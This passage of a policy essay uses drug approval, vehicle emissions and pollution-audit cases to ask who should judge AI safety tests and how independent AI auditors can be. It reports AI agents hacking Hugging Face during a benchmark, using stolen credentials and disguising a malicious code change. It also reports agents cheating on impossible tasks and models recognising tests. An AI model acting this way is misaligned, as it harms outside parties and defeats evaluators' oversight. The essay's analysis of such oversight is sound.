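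Congressional investigators later called the approval process "rife with irregularities", Fortune (2022) reported. They counted at least 40 meetings between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, but the inspector general found only five in the official file for that period. Biogen replied that the FDA's internal review had found no evidence of impropriety, according to HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm*. The review also found that the collaboration had gone beyond the norm in some respects. Without full records, outsiders can't tell whether the two sides were working together on a scientific problem or looking for a way to get the drug approved.

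The inspector general's office examined 24 accelerated approvals and had similar concerns about three, including aducanumab. Three in 24 is not a fair estimate of how often the system fails, because the office deliberately included ten drugs that people had already criticised. The other two cases still show how a weak decision can last:

- **Eteplirsen**, for a fatal muscle disease. The FDA's review team thought the drug's effect on a muscle protein was too small to predict a benefit, but the head of the drug centre overruled it, partly out of concern that the company would run out of money for research. A reviewer of a later, similar drug doubted the evidence but felt bound by the earlier approvals. Eteplirsen's confirmatory trial, due in 2021, was still unfinished when the inspector general reported in 2025.
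- **HPC**, for preventing premature birth. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019, eight years after approval. The company refused to withdraw the drug, and the FDA did not remove it until April 2023.

Other public bodies acted on aducanumab. Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage in 2022 to patients in certain clinical trials, and Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. A developer that misjudges its own test faces no comparable outside intervention unless a regulator or court has power over it. But the FDA rejected a recommendation from the HHS Office of Inspector General to define which applications must go to its internal council on accelerated approval, and the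 office closed the recommendation in May 2026 without the FDA having adopted it.

### What later trials showed about amyloid

Biogen ended aducanumab's confirmatory trial when it withdrew the drug, so nobody knows what it would have found. Trials of related drugs provide mixed evidence about the surrogate. They measured decline on an 18-point dementia severity scale and measured amyloid on brain scans in centiloids, a standard unit.

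| Trial | Measured at | Amyloid compared with placebo | Decline on drug | Decline on placebo | Decline avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | 18 months | 59 centiloids lower | 1.21 points | 1.66 points | 27% |
| Gantenerumab, trial I | 27 months | 66 centiloids lower | 3.35 points | 3.65 points | 8% |
| Gantenerumab, trial II | 27 months | 56 centiloids lower | 2.82 points | 3.01 points | 6% |

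*Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* found a statistically significant benefit of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, which is small. Gantenerumab lowered amyloid by about as much as lecanemab, but the differences in decline between gantenerumab and placebo could easily have been due to chance, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Two Phase 3 Trials of Gantenerumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease*. Alzforum's *Gantenerumab Mystery* reports that gantenerumab removed only half as much amyloid as expected, and that scientists at a 2022 conference explained the result by arguing that the brain responds only once the plaque is completely gone. They may be right, but that would support complete plaque removal as the surrogate, which is narrower than the "reduction in amyloid beta plaques" in the FDA's table.

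In *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs*, Ren, Singh and colleagues (2025) used 23 trials of seven drugs to test whether treatments that removed more amyloid also slowed decline more. If amyloid were a perfect surrogate, a treatment that left it unchanged would do nothing for patients, and a treatment's effect on amyloid would exactly predict its effect on decline. Amyloid came fairly close when they combined all the drugs and used the dementia scale in the table above. The relationship was weak on a second scale, and they could not detect one on a third. The data were too sparse to conclude much about any single drug. Ren and colleagues also note that in 2021 nobody had compared drugs' effects on amyloid with their effects on patients across trials.

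Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect* (April 2026) is much harsher. It summarizes a review of 17 trials with 20,342 participants. The drugs removed amyloid but probably increased swelling and bleeding in the brain, and their average benefit was too small for patients to notice. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) reports critics' objection that only two of the trials tested drugs still in use, lecanemab and donanemab, so the failures lowered the average.

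That is a good objection to using the average to judge lecanemab, but a weaker defence of amyloid as a surrogate. A surrogate has to distinguish drugs that will help from drugs that won't, so the failed drugs count in judging it. Pink Sheet's *Relitigating Aduhelm* reports that Cavazzoni has cited lecanemab's success to defend the aducanumab decision. But a later drug's success can't show that the evidence was good enough in 2021, just as Opus 4.6's uneventful release didn't validate Anthropic's staff survey.

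### The official driving cycle

Car makers had an easier test to design for than drug companies, because it was the same every time. Until 2017, European regulators measured the emissions of new models on the New European Driving Cycle. A driver ran the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes. The cycle covered 11 kilometres at an average of about 34 kilometres an hour, with gentle acceleration and a short stretch at 120. A fixed cycle lets regulators compare cars fairly and repeat a disputed measurement, but it also lets engineers know exactly which conditions count.

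The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, compared official carbon dioxide figures with fuel records from ordinary drivers and company fleets. It found that new cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. Over the same period, the average official figure for new cars in the European Union fell from roughly 170 grams per kilometre to 120, a drop of 29%. Adjusted for the gap, average emissions on the road fell from about 185 grams per kilometre to 170, a drop of only 8%.

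Much of this was legal, so the test could become a much poorer proxy for emissions on the road without anyone cheating. The rules let manufacturers test with a fully charged battery, for example, or measure rolling resistance under unusually favourable conditions. Some technologies also helped more in the test than in normal driving. Engines that switch off when the car stops did well because the car was stationary for about a quarter of the test.

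Volkswagen did cheat on tests for a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, which diesel engines produce and which damage the lungs. American limits were stricter than European ones, so the ICCT expected diesels sold in the United States to be clean and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University, who in 2013 fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens met the limit when tested on rollers at a California state laboratory.

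The researchers published their results in May 2014. Their modest project had found the discrepancy but not its cause. California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but the Californian regulator retested them and still found high emissions. Volkswagen explained the discrepancy in September 2015, only after the regulators used their power to block sales by refusing to approve its 2016 diesels. It admitted that its software detected the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

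Since September 2017, new models in the EU have also had to pass a test on public roads. A driver takes the car through town, countryside and motorway for about 90 to 120 minutes with measuring equipment attached. Traffic, weather and route vary, so it is much harder for software to detect that the car is being tested. National governments softened the test before it began by agreeing in October 2015, weeks after Volkswagen's admission, that cars could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged this in court and won in 2018, but a higher court overturned the ruling in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case.

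The road test worked even in its softened form. Roadside measurements have found far lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under it than from earlier ones. But the official carbon dioxide figure still comes from a laboratory test, though a longer and more realistic one than before. The ICCT found that the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions had begun to grow again, from about 8% for cars registered in Germany in 2018 to 14% in 2022. New cars in the EU must now record their fuel use, so regulators can at least track the gap. In 2024 these records showed that plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure, largely because people drove on the battery much less than was assumed in the test.

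### What an AI regulator could borrow

Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised the test, but an AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone at the company intending it. A regulator that relied on one fixed test could therefore get a misleadingly good result from an honest developer.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) also warns that developers can train a model on the questions it will face, and suggests that regulators keep some tests confidential. Secret questions prevent memorisation, but a model may still detect that it is being tested. Sampling its behaviour in ordinary use would be closer to a road test, as would varying the tasks and settings so much that a test has no familiar signs. Either approach would make results harder to compare between companies, as road tests do for cars.

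The aducanumab case suggests that a regulator should say which proxy it will rely on before it sees the results. If it changes its mind, it should ask its outside advisers whether the new proxy is valid. It should also publish its staff's objections. The FDA could have reached the same decision under these rules, but the public would have known that its advisers had never voted on the proxy it used.

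FDA staff identified the weaknesses in the evidence on heart drugs and on aducanumab, but the agency approved the drugs anyway, so lack of expertise was not the main problem in the medical cases. An AI regulator might not even have staff who can identify such weaknesses. In 2024 Jones estimated that the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the EU, had perhaps fewer than 100 people to cover a huge field. UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the shortage is partly due to money and priorities.

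Later outcomes are harder to replace. CAST answered its question by counting 78 deaths among 1,455 people, the amyloid drugs have been tested in 20,000 trial participants, and engineers can measure exhaust emissions. But nobody can wait for a series of AI-assisted pandemics to find out which virology score predicts them. Even for less extreme harms, Jones told Frazier and colleagues, researchers lack a historical record linking pre-release tests to models' later behavior. Jones proposes building one from incident reports and monitoring. That could work for fraud or hacking, where small incidents are common, but it would provide little evidence about dangers that have never occurred.

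A regulator could still use Ren and colleagues' method and fund the comparison of weaker and stronger models that the trial by Hong and colleagues could not make. That could show whether a model's virology scores predict how much it helps people in a laboratory, but what this implies about the risk of a real attack would remain a matter of judgement.

Without later outcomes to check against, a regulator should also use a "reasonably likely" proxy differently. Accelerated approval puts a drug on sale before its benefit is confirmed, and the risk falls mostly on patients who choose to take it. Releasing an AI model on that basis would expose people who never agreed to the risk, and if its weights were free to download, the regulator couldn't recall it. The lower standard makes more sense for restricting a model. A proxy that is reasonably likely to indicate danger could be enough to impose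 a temporary safeguard, while lifting the safeguard would require stronger evidence. Any such decision would also need an early expiry date, because AI models change quickly. HPC stayed on the market for nearly four years after its confirmatory trial failed, and an AI company may replace its leading model many times in that period.

Developers might welcome some of this. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society for *Under the radar?*, and concluded that existing tests seemed to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity more than regulators. Jones recalled that companies, academics and others "would love regulators to tell them" which evaluations they would need before anyone could declare a model safe. Sixteen interviews can't establish what the industry wants, and a company might ask for a clear requirement because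 it would be easier to meet. But a regulator can specify which harm a test must address and how strong the evidence must be without publishing the test.

The FDA does something similar for new surrogates by inviting a company to an early meeting to discuss whether the surrogate is feasible, what is still unknown about it and how to find out. The company gets guidance but still has to produce the evidence. Early meetings also create the kind of closeness between regulator and company that caused trouble over aducanumab, so an AI regulator that adopted them should keep full minutes. The FDA agreed to improve its records of meetings with companies after the inspector general's report, and the inspector general marked that change complete in May 2026.

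## Independent auditors as judges, and what makes them independent

An independent auditor has no model to sell and no minister to please, so it looks like a natural judge of whether a test supports a company's claims. A specialist organisation can also hire experts faster than most governments can, and it learns from examining several companies. But it usually needs a company's permission to see anything that isn't public, and someone has to pay for its work. An auditor can therefore be independent in some respects and not in others:

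- Independence of money means that its income doesn't depend on the company it judges or on what it concludes.
- Independence of people means that the staff who make the judgement have no jobs, shares or close relationships at stake.
- Independence of access means that the auditor chooses what to examine, and the company can't punish it by shutting it out.
- Independence of publication means that it can report its findings without the company's consent.

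### METR and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main attack began on 8 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigate on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of that work in unusual detail.

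The investigators accepted no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free credits for its models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that such credits are the main thing AI companies sell, so an evaluator that takes them isn't financially independent. The $400,000 is a weak example, because the investigators spent it on analysing OpenAI's own records and had nothing left over. The objection has more force against METR's general practice, because METR says it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Without them, it would have to pay for that work or drop some of it.

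METR is stricter about cash and has accepted none from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. By contrast, Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Apollo Research generally charges market rates to the companies it works for. It refuses any work whose payment depends on the outcome and bars staff from evaluating a company in which they have a financial interest, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

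Each policy leaves evaluators under some pressure. An evaluator on a market-rate contract has a reason to want another, and a donor with shares in an AI company may lose money if a finding lowers the share price. Transluce does publish its figures, and its study of how Claude responds to different users was not favourable to Anthropic.

Personal ties are harder to measure. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The lack of funding doesn't address the concern about relationships, and the timing addresses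 it only partly, because a person can have an interest in a company while an appointment is still under discussion. Nobody has produced evidence that the marriage affected the findings.

Evaluators have started to write rules for such cases. AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, requires each evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues.

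METR has a good reason to employ people from this small community. Its founder, Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, so METR needs staff who might otherwise work at those companies. An auditor who knew nobody in the field might not know where to look. But this doesn't justify letting staff judge a friend's or spouse's employer. As Gyges points out, an accountant who had lived with or dated the person under audit would normally have to step aside. METR could adopt the same rule, but it has only about 35 employees, many with friends at AI companies, and might soon run out of people to assign.

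### What OpenAI let the investigators see and publish

OpenAI chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI told them it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

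Within those limits, the investigators checked whether OpenAI had given them a complete set of transcripts. They first worked from about 285 that the company had selected, and pointed out in their draft reports that the set was incomplete. OpenAI twice invited them back and eventually provided about 1,300. To check the new set, they took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had posted to one another and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. A good auditor does this kind of checking, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. If the company had refused to provide more transcripts, the investigators could only have said so in their report.

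Many of the transcripts were far too long for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. Sol produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent, for example, had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no specific instance of Sol lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed. They also thought they couldn't have done the investigation in the time without AI.

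A model from another developer could have partially checked Sol by re-reading a sample of the transcripts. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send its records to a competitor, but the investigators could have run a model with downloadable weights on OpenAI's own computers.

OpenAI let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, and kept the right to redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report had more than a hundred direct quotations from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. Its feedback also led the investigators to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text.

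A footnote in the report is more worrying than any of the redactions. The investigators write that they knew a report like theirs might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but a company has less need to censor an auditor that hopes to return. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the pressure to keep future access. Even an auditor with its own money and no friends at the company would feel that pressure unless it had a right to return.

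Other evaluations have had different terms. Outside testers of GPT-5 needed OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release work, but could publish freely about tests they ran independently on the released model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). METR (2026) disclosed that when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, it drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version. That assessment relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee.

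### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that such incentives change what auditors report comes from Gujarat, India, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

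About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random selection of plants soon after the audits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report that a plant met a limit when it didn't. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the worst polluters making most of the reductions. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend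 on finding more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The plants also had a reason to cut emissions, since Gujarat's regulator could punish serious polluters. Truthful audits might have had much less effect on emissions if nobody had been able to act on them.

The trial is strong evidence for changing who chooses and pays AI auditors, but repeat measurements would achieve less in AI. The engineers in Gujarat could directly measure what the law limited. A second team could rerun the Virology Capabilities Test and confirm a model's score, but both teams might be wrong about what the score implies for the risk of an attack. Better incentives would make auditors more willing to report an unwelcome result, but no better at recognising an invalid proxy. A closer equivalent to repeat measurement would be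 to give the same evidence to a second panel that doesn't know the first panel's verdict. Disagreement would show that the verdict depended on who gave it, but agreement would be less informative because both panels might share the same mistaken assumption.

The small number of AI companies also makes spot checks less reliable. If engineers re-check one reading in five and an auditor falsifies ten, there is an 89% chance that they re-check at least one of the false readings. An AI auditor might make only three major judgements a year, and at the same rate there would be about a 51% chance that nobody re-checked any of them. With so few judgements, someone should review them all.

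### Proposals for choosing and supervising auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest proposal for AI. It would give private auditors deep access to confidential information so that they could verify companies' claims about safety and security. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Contributors include staff of METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, organisations that would presumably do some of the auditing and so have an interest in the market the proposal would create.

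Because audits differ so much in depth, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence to place in one:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
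- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

These levels would stop a company from presenting a brief review as a thorough one. But they concern how far readers can trust the evidence, and a company could show its auditors every record and still persuade them to accept a poor proxy. Other parts of the proposal address validity more directly. Auditors could define their own metrics and criteria instead of checking only the company's. They would also state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when an important assumption stopped being true. For example, if an auditor had cleared a model partly because it did badly at a hacking task, the verdict would lapse once somebody built scaffolding that let the model succeed.

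To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial relationships and would require a waiting period before anyone moved between an AI company and an auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that supervises the accountants of listed companies. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. The METR disclosures show why such a body would be useful, since the people who now decide whether a METR employee's ties are too close all work for METR.

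A framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would require each large developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient evaluator.

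Assigning evaluators would take the choice away from the company, as the Gujarat trial did. The proposal is less clear about funding. Anthropic's summary says only that governments and industry should ensure that evaluators have it, but if a developer pays an evaluator's fee, the fee is itself a financial tie. A central fund to which every large developer had to contribute would avoid this. Ratings based on how satisfied companies were would reward leniency, so the ratings should depend on how well an evaluator's work stood up when someone else reviewed it. California faces the same choices. Its legislature has passed SB 813, under which the state must certify independent verification organizations by January 2028, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

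Curi reports that Elon Musk has instead suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review one another's models. A competitor would have the skill to review a model and little reason to be lenient, but it might exaggerate a rival's faults or copy its methods.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and for outside evaluators to check that it did. Each leading company would give the evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges) so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Krywko, evaluators at Anthropic would see about as much as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally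 privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an auditor can do no more with a million documents than with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Embedding would give them that access, but he thinks Amodei's plan is naive, because auditors who have a badge and a desk and go to the staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

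An auditor could keep most of the benefit of embedding staff in a company by splitting the job. The embedded staff would collect evidence and question employees, and colleagues who had never worked on site would decide what the evidence showed. This would take longer, and the judges would depend on what the embedded staff chose to pass on, but it would still be safer than letting people who may have befriended the company's engineers rule on their work.

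The comparison with banks is weak, as Gyges argues. Bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't make them leave, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. The number of auditors is also a problem, since Anthropic employs thousands of people. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands.

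According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment and access to internal tools. Three weeks later METR published two assessments based on extensive confidential information, and neither suggests that working so closely with Anthropic had stopped it from reporting unwelcome findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The other assessment found that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*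 (2026) reported this less than two months after Amodei had called for a slowdown. These are good signs, but three weeks is too short to show whether friendships with Anthropic's staff will affect METR's judgement.

The worry about redaction has proved better founded. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that it could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is much better than silence. But much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so a second opinion would have been especially valuable, and readers could not form one.

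Edwards told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A rule protecting unfavourable findings has limited use if the company can redact the evidence for them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted report and send the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. A second auditor could also read the full report and say publicly whether it agreed. Either step would let someone outside the company and METR check the reasoning without revealing trade secrets to competitors.

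### Whether companies act on what auditors find

An auditor's findings can be correct and still have no effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, tried to measure how often companies respond to such findings. Its four researchers collected 449 evaluations of advanced models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The evaluations contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard. The researchers classed 179 of the 211 as significant risks.

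For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly linked to the finding. They also found some sign that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

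The 86% may overstate how many findings companies ignored, because the study counts a fault as having no response if the company fixed it quietly or without crediting an outsider. But even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have left 77 significant findings, or 43% of the total, without a proportionate response. The study also doesn't compare these findings with problems that companies discovered themselves, so it can't show whether they neglect outsiders' findings in particular. It shows most clearly that the public usually can't tell whether an outside evaluation made any difference.

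Outside testers sometimes can't tell whether safeguards work either. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, UK AISI was unable to verify that the final version of the model's safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The article adds that companies have no obligation to listen to outside testers.

Some critics go further and argue that outside evaluations do harm because they give companies credibility they haven't earned. Gyges calls the plan to embed METR a "fig leaf". A commenter on the forum edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators but complained that OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without real scrutiny. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates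 plane crashes in the United States.

The defenders mainly reply that the alternative at present is usually a company's own account. One of the forum's editors accepted that the investigation was limited but thought it "much better than just having a first party report". The Hugging Face investigators argued much the same, and hoped to set a precedent for bringing in outsiders early. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight.

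Both sides have a point, and which is right about a given report depends largely on how the company uses it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is fairly restrained, describing the work as a third-party assessment of the models' behaviour that informed the company's analysis. Citing the same work as evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were now adequate would have been misleading, because the agreement had excluded safeguards. To reduce this danger, a company that cites an outside evaluation in support of a claim should say whether the evaluator examined that claim and agreed with it.

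### Judging a test one has designed

If auditors define their own metrics, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, the developer loses its influence over the proxy, but the auditor may be judging its own work. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR recommends methods for assessing whether people could lose control of AI, and it also carries out such assessments. When it reviewed Anthropic's staff survey, it relied partly on its own measurements of what the model could do. SecureBio had the same double role with the Virology Capabilities Test.

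An auditor that designs its own test knows the test's weaknesses better than anyone and doesn't profit when a model passes. But it does have an interest in the test's reputation, because a method that governments and companies accept brings its designer influence, funding and more work. The auditor is therefore tempted to conclude that its test is informative, whereas a developer is tempted to conclude that its model is safe. The auditor's mistake could lead to a false alarm as easily as to false reassurance.

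The Hugging Face incident shows that people who didn't design a test can find flaws in it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks a model to hack into a program through one specified flaw. An estimated 30–40% of the programs can't be hacked that way, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that these impossible tasks had driven the agents to look for ways to cheat. They also learned that OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how a model had obtained its answer, so a model that cheated could have scored as well as one that hacked the program as intended. The investigators examined the benchmark's role only because OpenAI had asked them to.

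A designer should explain and defend its test, as the *Standards* require of any test maker, but somebody else should decide whether the evidence supports the intended use. Evaluators could begin by reviewing one another's methods. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR already offers to help governments and other auditors run protocols it designs, but they could run a protocol without questioning it. Evaluators also tend to know one another and to have similar ideas about how AI might go wrong, so a panel of evaluators alone could approve an assumption they all share. For a biology test, the panel should include a working virologist and a specialist in measurement, neither of whom makes a living from AI safety.

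## Who decides under the laws and orders now in force

Existing law rarely names anyone to decide whether a safety proxy is valid. Legislatures and governments have granted other powers, such as approving auditors, setting thresholds and demanding access to models, and the decision falls to whoever holds them. California leaves the decision mostly to developers and the auditors they hire. The US federal government has given it to an intelligence agency. In the European Union, developers decide first and a regulator can then disagree. New York City's law on hiring software concerns a much smaller danger, but it is old enough that researchers have measured how companies respond to it.

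### What SB 53 leaves to developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The legislature defined the harm that developers must assess but left them to choose the tests and thresholds. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a framework explaining how they assess such risks and which thresholds they use, and must summarise their assessment when they release a new model.

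The state mostly gets involved when something goes wrong. The Governor of California (2025) announced that the law would let companies and the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, protect whistleblowers, and allow the Attorney General to seek civil penalties for noncompliance. But a developer still complies if it publishes a weak test, follows it and describes it honestly.

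An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators dropped that requirement. It would have done little to establish whether a proxy was valid, because the auditor would have checked whether the company had followed its own protocol. For example, an auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic surveyed its staff as planned without asking whether the answers were evidence of anything.

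### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 is the closest California has to a law about who judges AI tests, and its drafts contained several different answers. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, then replaced the whole text a month later.

The new version would have given the decision to private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a prospective certifier would give the Attorney General a plan that included its own evaluation methods. The Attorney General would decide whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", but could not change it. If the certifier then approved a model, anyone sued over injuries or property damage the model caused would have a complete defence, except against claims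 of intentional misconduct.

A private body's opinion of a test would therefore have bound the courts. The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety faults and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have held the company or the developer liable. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and estimated that only a handful of bodies were qualified.

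Supporters, including a group of academics, argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies and that independent experts could set strong standards while still answering to government. That is a fair argument for letting experts propose tests, but it gives no reason to make courts accept the result. In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption, so the court would assume the developer had taken due care unless the injured person produced evidence that it hadn't.

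By January 2026, the bill gave the Attorney General's role to a new state commission. The commission would designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would certify models and withdraw certificates, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes. The bill no longer offered companies protection in court. TechNet, an industry group, now complained that the bill lacked clear incentives. The complaint has some merit, because a company gains much less from a certificate without legal protection.

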